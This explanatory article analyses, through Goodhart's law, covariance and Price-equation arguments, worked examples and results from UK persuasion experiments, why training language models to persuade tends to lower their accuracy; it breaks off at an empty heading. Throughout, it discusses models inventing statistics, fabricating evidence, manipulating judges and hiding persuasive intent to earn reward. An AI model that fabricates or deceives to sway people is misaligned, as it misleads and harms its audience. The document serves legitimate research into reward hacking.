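# Why training language models to persuade lowers their accuracy: the Goodhart explanation

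## Persuasion training and Goodhart's law

Persuasion training means training or filtering a language model according to how much it sways an audience, as measured by, for example, the change in a voter's attitude, the probability a juror puts on guilt, or a shopper's choice between two sales pitches. Researchers who have checked the claims of models trained or filtered this way have usually found more false ones than before. A common explanation is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Persuasion is easy to measure, but the measure includes no check on whether claims are true, so a model that learns from it may become more persuasive and less accurate.

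### Post-training and its measures

A language model gains most of its knowledge and fluency in pre-training, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training. In the best-known form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression, because a single number has to represent everything a person might want from a reply, including truth. Persuasion training uses the same process with a score that measures persuasion.

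Researchers usually measure persuasion by belief shift, and the largest experiments on it come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements on a 0–100 scale. The participants then talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial rating. The control group is needed because people may answer the same question differently the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. Commercial models without any persuasion training moved opinion by about 10 points.

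Other researchers replace the human audience with a language model, which is cheaper and allows far more rounds of training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, have a model play a juror who states a probability of conviction after each speech. Belief shift is the final probability minus the initial one, which the researchers set at 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, have simulated customers, voters and social media users read two messages and pick one instead of rating them, and a model succeeds by winning more than half of these contests. This measures persuasion more loosely, because a customer who would buy neither product still has to choose a pitch.

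The UK experiments measured claim accuracy in two steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first extracted every fact-checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of the same model with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. By that standard, 81% were accurate. To test the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to review 198 messages. The human and machine accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84, which is good agreement for a task like this. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the validation is less direct for the later models that turned out to be less accurate.

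Accuracy here is the share of a model's claims that are accurate, so the number of false claims can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a model goes from five claims per conversation to ten, and 80% are accurate in both cases, its false claims double from one to two. It therefore helps to also track claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation.

Studies with simulated audiences tend to check claims against a document rather than against the world. Wei and colleagues give the model a fixed list of evidence from a historical criminal trial and count fabrications, meaning claims that the model presents as evidence but that nothing on the list supports. Such a claim counts as a fabrication even if it happens to be historically true. They call a fabrication deception if the model can recognize that the claim lacks support, and hallucination if it cannot.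 They classify distortions of listed evidence separately, as misrepresentation. El and Zou have GPT-4o compare each message with the product description, candidate biography or news article behind it, and report the percentage of messages with a problem. Because "less accurate" means somewhat different things in different studies, their percentages are not comparable.

### Four ways of using a persuasion signal

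The least invasive method, best-of-k selection, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes k candidate replies, a reward model predicts how persuasive each would be, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations and had it choose among at least 12 candidates at every turn. Selection makes high-scoring replies more frequent, but each is one the model could have written anyway.

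Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues does change the model. The same team trained models to imitate about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations. The researchers select for persuasiveness only once, when they choose the conversations. The model then copies whatever those conversations contain, so it could well become more accurate if a more careful model wrote them.

El and Zou use rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on the messages an audience preferred. The model writes two pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers vote, and the researchers keep only the winning pitch and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the winning pitches. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments on both pitches, on the theory that comments show which parts of a pitch worked.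 Both methods use the model's own output instead of having it imitate someone else's dialogues.

Reinforcement learning on belief shift applies the most sustained pressure of the four. After each round of attempts, the model is rewarded and becomes more likely to do what its high-scoring attempts did, and the updated model makes the next attempts. In Wei and colleagues' set-up, the model plays a prosecutor who makes three speeches. Its reward is the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Training runs for 100 steps. A habit that is rare in the original model, and would seldom appear among a dozen candidates, can become routine by the end of such a run.

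### Goodhart's law and its four varieties

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central banks hoped to steer the economy by controlling quantities, such as the stock of money, that had so far been correlated with the outcomes they cared about. Goodhart warned that any such statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know the law in a later, broader wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

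The broad wording of Goodhart's law covers several different failures, four of which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes. The paper describes a regulator who cannot observe a goal directly and so selects on a proxy, a measurable quantity that has so far correlated with the goal. In persuasion training, the proxy is belief shift. If a developer wants only to change people's beliefs, belief shift is the goal itself, and the training has worked as the developer intended; false claims harm the audience instead, which is how El and Zou see the commercial case. Goodhart's law applies when someone wants a model to persuade through accurate argument but trains it on persuasion alone.

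*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variety and the only unavoidable one. Any imperfect proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy selects partly for error. A reply may score well on belief shift partly because its argument is good and partly because the listener was already about to change their mind. In the simplest model, selection still improves the goal, but by less than the proxy does, so this variety alone gives no reason for accuracy to fall.

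In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In ordinary conversations, replies with more facts might be more persuasive and about as accurate as the rest. But a model pushed to make 25 claims per conversation may run out of facts it knows well. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a plain-language account of the UK experiments, offers roughly this as a possible reason for the drop in accuracy.

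*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something tied to it, in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In persuasion, precise figures can play the same role as length. Well-informed speakers quote them and also tend to be right, but learning to quote more figures does not make a model better informed.

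*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals that acts on the proxy in ways the regulator did not intend. A model that invents citations because it has inferred that its audience cannot look them up would be an example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies and cautioned that their results might not hold for stronger models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulation of the judge among the known ways models exploit a reward.

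Manheim and Garrabrant note that the varieties of Goodhart's law often occur together. In persuasion training, they are hard to tell apart from the model's output alone. An invented statistic looks the same whether the model ran out of real ones, learned that numbers score well, or was trying to deceive.

### The argument and its disputed step

Applied to persuasion training, the Goodhart explanation runs as follows.

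1. The training signal records how far the audience moved.
2. The truth of the model's claims is not part of the signal.
3. Optimization raises what the signal records.
4. So the accuracy of the model's claims may fall.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of the reward as researchers write it down, and telling the model to be honest does not change that. El and Zou's prompt told their models to stay truthful, but this instruction played no part in which messages they kept. Truth could still affect the reward indirectly if the audience knows enough to reject false claims. This is unlikely in El and Zou's set-up, because the audience's choice depends only on the simulated person's profile and the two messages. The third premise holds when the training method works, but some methods don't. In the UK experiments, for example, supervised fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues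 produced no reliable gain in persuasion.

The dispute is about the step from these premises to the conclusion, where the word "may" hides a gap. A quantity that the training signal leaves out could fall, rise or stay the same. Belief shift also leaves out spelling, and nobody expects persuasion training to ruin a model's spelling. The abstract theory gives no single answer either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether optimizing a proxy merely stops helping or does active harm depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. The explanation therefore needs a mechanism by which training for belief shift lowers accuracy, and there are three candidates.

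Under direct selection, false claims earn more reward than otherwise similar true ones. This might happen because a model can invent a statistic large enough to support its argument, while the true figure may be too small.

Under indirect selection, training rewards some feature other than falsehood, such as a large number of specific claims, and produces errors as a side effect. A model that could make as many specific claims without the errors would persuade just as well.

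The remaining possibility is that falsehood goes unpenalized. The reward is the same whether a claim is true or false, and no other feature introduces errors, but nothing in training keeps the model accurate either. Wang and colleagues describe the general situation, in which a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and optimization drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. When a model has to argue for a position with little evidence, inventing support is often easier.

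The UK team leans towards indirect selection. Hackenburg and colleagues say that most of their results fit equally well whether inaccuracy is a cause of persuasion or a byproduct. They then report some evidence that it is a byproduct, in particular that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. AISI says explicitly that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. El and Zou also call the harmful behaviour a byproduct, but they mean a byproduct of competition for an audience, which is compatible with all three answers.

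Wei and colleagues come closest to the explanation that training fails to penalize falsehood. In their view, the reward does not distinguish aligned strategies from misaligned ones, since both can accompany large belief shifts, so training can settle on whichever high-reward behaviour is easiest to find. Their data complicate this explanation a little. Logical appeals were associated with larger shifts, but false information and misrepresentation were among the strategies with the strongest association, which direct selection for falsehood would also produce. A correlation across conversations does not separate the effect of an invented fact from the effect of the detail and confidence that came with it.

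## How selecting for persuasion can change accuracy

Persuasion training changes how often a model gives each of its possible replies. Accuracy falls if less accurate replies tend to get higher rewards, and rises if more accurate replies do. If reward and accuracy are uncorrelated, accuracy stays the same, even though the reward doesn't measure truth.

### The covariance result

Suppose a model gives reply y to a prompt with probability p(y). Each reply has an accuracy a(y), the share of its claims that are true, and a reward R(y), the belief shift it produces. A simple model of training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(βR(y)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here β is the strength of the training. At β = 0 the probabilities are unchanged, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the replies with the highest reward.

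Exponential reweighting is the exact solution to a common training problem. Developers often train a model to maximize average reward minus a weighted penalty on its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the exact solution, β equals one divided by the penalty's weight, though real training only approximates that solution.

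After reweighting, mean accuracy is

A(β) = Σ a(y) p(y) exp(βR(y)) / Σ p(y) exp(βR(y)),

where both sums run over all possible replies. Differentiating this fraction with respect to β, using the quotient rule, gives

dA/dβ = mean(a × R) − mean(a) × mean(R) = Cov(a, R).

The covariance is positive when accurate replies tend to earn above-average rewards, negative when they tend to earn below-average ones, and zero when there is no linear relationship. The derivation doesn't require a to be accuracy, so the same rule holds for a reply's length, politeness or spelling. This is why training for persuasion can leave spelling out of the reward without making it worse. Likewise, leaving accuracy out of the reward is not enough to lower it. Accuracy must also covary negatively with what the reward measures.

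The formula averages over the model's replies at the current β, so the covariance can change as training proceeds. The total change in accuracy is the sum of the small changes during training, so accuracy can rise or fall by the end even if the covariance starts at zero.

The relevant covariance between accuracy and persuasiveness is also the one among replies to the same prompt, because training changes a model's replies but not the prompts it receives. Suppose that on some topics evidence is scarce and people hold their opinions loosely. Conversations on those topics would show large belief shifts and many false claims, so a researcher who pooled all topics would find a negative correlation between accuracy and persuasion. But if the true and false replies on each topic were equally persuasive, selecting for persuasion would not change accuracy.

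The rule needs one more adjustment when replies differ in how many claims they make. Claim accuracy pools the claims from all replies, so a reply with 20 claims counts for more than a reply with two. The rule therefore applies separately to the number of true claims and to the total number of claims, and claim accuracy is the first result divided by the second.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is arguing for some policy and each reply makes a single claim. 50% of its replies are vague and true, 35% are specific and true, and 15% are specific and false. A vague reply might say that many economists support the policy, while a specific one might quote a statistic. The model is right 85% of the time. A reward model then picks the highest-scoring of 12 candidate replies, breaking ties at random.

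If all replies score the same, whether true or false, the pick is random and accuracy stays at 85%. Unpenalized falsehood therefore doesn't lower accuracy on its own.

Now suppose vague replies score 4 and specific ones score 8, whether true or false. The winner will be specific unless all 12 candidates are vague, which happens about once in 4,000 times. Of the specific replies, 35 out of 50 are true, so accuracy drops to 70%. This is indirect selection, because specific replies earn a higher reward and are also where the model makes its mistakes.

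Raising the score of specific false replies to 9 gives an example of direct selection. One such reply among the 12 candidates is then enough to win, so the final reply is true only if none of the candidates is false. Accuracy therefore falls to 0.85¹², or about 14%.

Finally, suppose the audience notices some errors, so specific false replies score 7. A false reply now wins only if no candidate is both specific and true, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Accuracy rises above 99%, even though vague replies, which are always true, are almost never selected.

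| Scores: vague true / specific true / specific false | Covariance at the start | Accuracy, best of 2 | Accuracy, best of 12 | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 85% | 85% | Unpenalized falsehood |
| 4 / 8 / 8 | −0.30 | 78% | 70% | Indirect selection |
| 4 / 8 / 9 | −0.43 | 72% | 14% | Direct selection on top of indirect |
| 4 / 8 / 7 | −0.17 | 83% | 99% | Falsehood penalized |

The last row shows why the covariance at the start, or a test of only light selection, can mislead about heavy selection. The covariance starts negative because a false reply, which scores 7, beats the many vague replies, which score 4. Picking the best of two therefore lowers accuracy slightly, to 83%. With more candidates, there is nearly always a specific true reply, which scores 8 and beats the false ones. The covariance then becomes positive, and accuracy rises.

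The covariance splits into two parts, one for each mechanism. The first compares vague replies with specific ones, and the second compares true and false replies that are equally specific. With scores of 4, 8 and 8, the whole −0.30 comes from the first part. Raising the score of the false replies to 9 makes the second part −0.105, and lowering it to 7 makes it +0.105. The first part also changes slightly, because the false replies are included in the average for specific ones. A test for direct selection therefore has to compare true and false claims that are alike in detail, confidence and length.

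The example exaggerates how much a one-point difference matters, because it has no noise. A real reward model predicts persuasion with error. If its errors were much larger than one point but small compared with the four-point gap between vague and specific, it would often fail to distinguish an 8 from a 7 or a 9, and accuracy would be nearer 70% in both cases. Such noise weakens indirect selection less than direct selection, because indirect selection relies on a larger gap in this example.

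### How weak a correlation is enough

Real replies don't come in three kinds with fixed scores. A more realistic approximation treats persuasion scores as normally distributed and assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line with the score. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy across replies to the same prompt, and ρ the correlation between accuracy and score. Choosing the best of k candidates then changes average accuracy by

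ρ × σ × eₖ,

where eₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 candidates it is about 1.63, and for 20 about 1.87.

Suppose σ is 20 percentage points, which is about the spread in accuracy among replies with three independent claims, each 85% likely to be accurate. Best-of-12 selection then lowers accuracy by two points if ρ is only about −0.06, and best-of-20 selection does so if ρ is about −0.05. At a correlation of −0.06, persuasion scores account for less than half a percent of the variation in accuracy. Nobody would notice this by reading replies, and a study would need roughly 2,000 of them to have a good chance of detecting it. A study of a few hundred replies could therefore easily find no correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy even if selection causes a loss of this size.

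Adding more candidates increases the effect slowly. The value of eₖ for 1,000 candidates is 3.24, only twice that for 12, so a developer would have to generate more than 80 times as many replies to double the effect. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because repeated updates can move a model well beyond the range in which its original replies fell. Under the same assumptions, its effect on accuracy is ρ × σ times the rise in average reward, measured in standard deviations of the original model's rewards. However, there is little reason to expect this straight-line relationship to hold beyond the original range.

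The approximation also fails when scores take only a few distinct values. In the worked example with scores of 4, 8 and 7, it predicts that best-of-12 selection will lower accuracy to about 70%, but the true accuracy is above 99%. It works best when selection is mild and the score depends on many small influences.

### From reweighting to real training

Each update to a neural network changes weights that all its replies share, so it also changes the probabilities of many replies that never came up in training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the covariance result that allows for this. They replace the reward with ω, the probability of a reply after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of any trait is then the covariance between ω and the trait, plus a second term for any change in how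 the same reply scores on the trait.

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. The second term is zero for the truth of a claim about the world, because a false sentence is equally false whichever version of the model writes it. If training reweights replies by exp(βR), ω depends only on the reward, and for small updates the equation reduces to the covariance between accuracy and reward.

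The researchers call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it but training still makes it more or less common. In their main experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. After 100 updates, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

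Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, showed almost no tendency to do so. The models learned to follow hints that were better than guessing because this is an easy way for a weak model to earn reward. The example question in the paper has four options, so a hint that is right half the time is twice as good as guessing, while one that is right a quarter of the time is no better.

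Here training rewarded true answers, yet it still produced a habit that led to false ones when the hints changed. So leaving truth out of the reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. Training for persuasion might similarly produce a habit such as quoting figures, which might cause few errors on topics the model knows well and many on topics it doesn't.

In these experiments, the equation's estimate of how far the models had come to follow hints differed from the measured value by less than 0.033 on average. Because the Price equation is true by definition, this close match shows only that researchers can estimate the covariance well from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes after the fact, not to forecast them. Forecasting them would require knowing how the covariance itself will change. In the worked example, the covariance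 changes sign, so a forecast from the first step goes badly wrong.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check each answer. It finds that the frequencies of a model's solutions follow a noisy version of the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type becomes more common at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average. When each reply's reward is fixed, the noise-free equation produces exponential reweighting.

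Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common in reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively so that developers can find the one that makes an unwanted trait spread and remove it, instead of treating the symptom. The covariance result is a simpler tool for the same purpose. For example, if training selects for false claims directly, the reward needs to penalize them, but if it selects for them indirectly, it might be enough to stop rewarding the feature that brings the errors.

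### What the theorems on proxy error add

Much of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law starts from the picture behind regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the simplest case. Let X be the goal and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, and suppose for simplicity that both average zero. If a reply has a proxy score of s, the expected value of the goal is

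s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the goal and the error vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of the goal. The fraction can be small, but the goal always rises with the proxy because their covariance equals the variance of the goal, which is positive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton nevertheless observed a decline. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. As they optimized against the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. They concluded that either the errors didn't fit the assumptions or another variety of Goodhart's law was involved. They tested best-of-n selection with up to 60,000 candidates, a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the natural-log unit of information). Best-of-12 selection has a KL divergence of only about 1.6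 nats, so it may not produce declines that appear at the far end of their curves.

Allowing extreme errors is one way to break the assumptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines the correlation between the goal and the measure among only the top-scoring options. Goodhart's law is *weak* if this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, making further optimization useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, making further optimization harmful. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal with an upper limit, the goal improves for a while and then stays level. The strong version appears when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so enormous errors are much more common than enormous successes.

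El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that, when errors have thick tails, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is here the overall correlation between the goal and the measure. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Choosing the best of 12 candidates keeps roughly the top 8%, which would require a correlation of about 0.997. Any measure of persuasion is unlikely to track honest persuasion that closely, so if the errors did have thick tails, 12 candidates would already be too many.

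*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. It can do this by occasionally producing an extremely overrated reply. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the model arbitrarily useful.

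These theorems do not explain how training to persuade could make a model less accurate than it was before. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus an independent error of any kind. An accurate reply needs less of a boost from the error to pass a given threshold than an inaccurate one does, so accurate replies pass at least as often. Selection therefore cannot push average accuracy below its starting level. In the strong version of Goodhart's law, accuracy ends up lower than if training had stopped earlier, and the "catastrophe" that Kwa and colleagues describe is a return to the original model's level. If a model becomes less accurate than it was before training, the errors in its reward must have depended on accuracy.

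Kwa and colleagues write that the assumption of independence seems to fail in practice, and that weaker assumptions that look sufficient often aren't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where independence fails. The error averages zero at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so optimization drives the goal down without limit.

A milder version of this can happen without heavy tails. In the worked example, suppose instead that every true reply scores 6, and false replies score 4 or 8 with equal probability. True and false replies now have the same average score, so the covariance at the start is zero. But 7.5% of all replies are false ones with a score of 8, and there is a 61% chance that at least one of them is among 12 candidates. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate therefore lowers accuracy from 85% to 39%. Under strong selection, accuracy depends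 on which replies get the highest scores, and a comparison of averages can miss this.

This could plausibly happen in persuasion, where a model can invent a statistic of any size. Some invented statistics will be implausible and put the audience off, while others will be exactly what the argument needs. Invented evidence might therefore be no more persuasive than real evidence on average but still account for many of the most persuasive replies.

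Unlimited errors, by contrast, are not much of a concern when the reward is measured belief shift. An attitude on a 0–100 scale can move by at most 100 points, and a juror who starts at a conviction probability of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome they describe. A reward model's prediction of belief shift may not have such limits, but the reward models they examined, which predict human preferences, seemed to have light tails. They searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and a model that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

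### Competition for limited resources

One possible source of a negative covariance is competition for limited resources. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees who divide their effort among several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks and pays for those, employees shift effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. Stronger incentives on the measured tasks make employees neglect the others more, so an employer who cares about all the tasks may do better with a fixed salary.

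Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the idea to AI in 2020. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Resources used on the omitted attributes don't improve the objective, so optimization pushes those attributes towards their minimum. This conclusion is much stronger than the covariance result alone, which doesn't establish whether there is a trade-off, because here the shared limit on resources creates one.

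For a language model, the limited resource could be the length of a reply. Suppose a reply has room for 100 words, and a claim takes 20 words without a qualification or 25 with one. The model can then make five unqualified claims or four qualified ones. If each claim persuades the audience about equally with or without a qualification, training will favour the five unqualified claims. If some of those claims are true only when qualified, accuracy falls. The same could happen to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. A model could use it to check facts or to plan how to persuade the audience, and only the second use reliably earns reward.

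This argument applies when accuracy competes with persuasion, as when being accurate requires a search, a caveat, or giving up a convenient claim. When a model already knows the correct figure, there is no trade-off, because stating it takes no more words than stating an incorrect one. The argument also assumes that extra effort on persuasion keeps making the output more persuasive. If those gains level off, a model may have resources to spare for accuracy, though nothing in the reward makes it use them that way.

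### Drift without selection

Accuracy could also fall without any covariance between truth and reward. Developers normally train a model to be honest before anyone trains it to persuade. If persuasion training neither rewards nor penalizes honesty, nothing maintains the earlier training, and many updates for persuasion might gradually undo it. The loss would still appear in the Price equation as a negative covariance between accuracy and ω, the change in a reply's probability. But it would result from spillover between replies that share the same weights, and the reward would not determine its direction.

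A similar process occurs in biology. When a trait stops mattering for survival, mutations that damage it can accumulate, and a complicated trait tends to decay because there are more ways to break it than to improve it. Cave fish that have lost their eyes are an example, though selection may also have contributed to the loss. The analogy would apply to a language model if most disturbances to its weights made it less truthful. That is plausible for a habit such as admitting uncertainty, which post-training has to teach, but less plausible for well-known facts, which pre-training has reinforced through many different texts.

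Chance can also change accuracy. Audiences react unpredictably, so in any small batch some false replies will happen to get more reward than true ones, and some true replies more than false ones. Updates based on these chance differences raise accuracy as often as they lower it. Their effects can still accumulate, because a reply that happens to get more reward early becomes more common and has more chances to be rewarded later. In the simplest evolutionary models of neutral drift, one type eventually takes over, and each type's chance of doing so equals its initial share. If the three kinds of reply in the worked example all got the same reward on average, about 15% of very long training runs would end with a model that makes only false claims, and the other 85% with one that makes none.

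The limited evidence so far suggests that drift is small over short runs. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, models trained without hints barely changed in how much they followed wrong hints. In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve word problems. Five of the features had almost no correlation with reward at the start, and they stayed close to their initial levels overall. Features with a positive correlation generally rose, and those with a negative one fell. But training lasted only 20 steps, with a small KL penalty, and the researchers had frozen the layers in which they measured the features. These results therefore don't show how hundreds of steps of persuasion training would affect a model's tendency to be honest.

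A KL penalty offers some protection against drift because it keeps all of the model's behavior, including its honesty, near the starting point, but it doesn't specifically protect truth. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a penalty had about the same effect on the large reward model's score as stopping training early, and gave no better score at a given distance from the original model.

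Repeating the same training from the same starting model would help separate these causes. Accuracy should rise in some runs and fall in others if chance is responsible, but fall in most runs if the cause is selection or the decay of honesty training. Shuffling the rewards at random among the replies to each prompt would then distinguish selection from decay, because it destroys any covariance between reward and truth. A loss of accuracy that persists in the shuffled runs must come from the disturbance that training itself causes.

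## Picking replies with a reward model

Best-of-k selection is a useful test of the Goodhart explanation because it doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken earlier training in honesty. If accuracy falls, the most likely reason is that the reward model tends to give higher scores to less accurate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with real people as the audience, and found a small drop in accuracy.

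### The three UK studies

The researchers recruited 42,357 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many took part more than once, so the researchers report 76,977 participants across three studies. The conversations covered 707 political positions, for example that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public.

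The attitude score in these studies averages three answers: whether the participant supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (with the scale reversed), and whether it would have good consequences. Conversations could last two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The model's instructions gave it a position to argue for and told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. In most conditions, the instructions also set one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

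The first study measured 13 models without persuasion training and provided the conversations used to train later ones. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on participants' beliefs remained, so the shifts in these experiments were more than momentary reactions. The second study tested persuasion training, and the third applied the reward model to newer commercial models.

### How the reward model worked

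The reward model's 56,283 training conversations came from the first study. The main text describes them all as conversations with GPT-4o, but the supplement describes them as the study's complete chat data. Only about 32,000 of the study's persuasive conversations were with GPT-4o, so the reward model probably learned from other models' replies too.

The researchers cut each conversation off after every turn, so a conversation with seven turns gave seven partial ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict four things from each partial conversation:

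- how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be
- whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up
- what the participant would write next
- how the participant would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy

Only the first prediction was used to choose replies. The others were included to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

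In the second study, the reward model chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn and made about five such choices in a typical conversation. In the third study, it chose among 20 candidates at each turn.

The researchers could have made this process favor accurate replies in several ways. They could have told the generating model to be honest, but its standard instructions included nothing about honesty. They could have trained the reward model to predict accuracy as well as persuasion, but they had no accuracy ratings to train it on, because they began fact-checking on 1 April 2025, more than three weeks after the second study had started. They could also have checked the candidates before sending one, but the 12 candidates together contained roughly ten checkable claims, and checking them would have kept the participant waiting. Of what the reward model did learn to predict, the ratings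 for learning and strength of argument are the closest to measures of accuracy, but a reply with an invented statistic can be rated highly on both.

Accuracy could still have affected the reward model's scores indirectly, through the audience's own knowledge. GPT-4o can recognize many false claims, so if these had put off participants in the first study, the reward model could have learned to give lower scores to replies that contained them.

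### Results on Llama 3.1

The main test used the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The researchers started with the pre-trained models rather than Meta's chat versions, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 ordinary conversations from a public dataset, after removing any in which the model refused a request. These are the "unmodified" models below.

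Each size came in four versions: unmodified, with the reward model choosing its replies, with supervised fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, and with both. About 19,300 participants each talked to one of the eight systems. The table gives each system's persuasive effect compared with the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Model | Unmodified | Reward model | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
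| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 6.72 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 7.81 | 9.93 |

With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.55 points in the same study. Fine-tuning made little difference, with or without the reward model.

The second table gives each method's average effect on persuasion, accuracy and the number of claims, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An effect is not statistically significant if its interval includes zero.

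| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Claim accuracy (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) | +1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) |
| Fine-tuning, Llama | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) |
| Reward model, commercial models, 12 candidates | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) | +0.11 (−0.35 to 0.58) |
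| Reward model, commercial models, 20 candidates | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) | +0.32 (−0.01 to 0.65) |

The first row shows the result the Goodhart explanation predicts. Choosing replies for persuasion made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. They also made more claims, although their conversations were slightly shorter.

The number of false claims rises by more than the fall in accuracy suggests. If a conversation has five claims and 75% are accurate, roughly the level in this study, it contains 1.25 false claims on average. Adding 1.15 claims and lowering accuracy by 2.2 points raises that to about 1.67, an increase of a third. About two thirds of that increase would have happened even if accuracy had stayed the same, because there are more claims. The number of true claims also rises, from 3.75 to about 4.5.

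Participants did not seem to notice any loss of quality. Their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" rose by 3.3 points out of 100 when the reward model chose the replies. Most of them probably read more true claims than they otherwise would have, but they had no easy way to tell which claims were true.

### Why imitation raised accuracy

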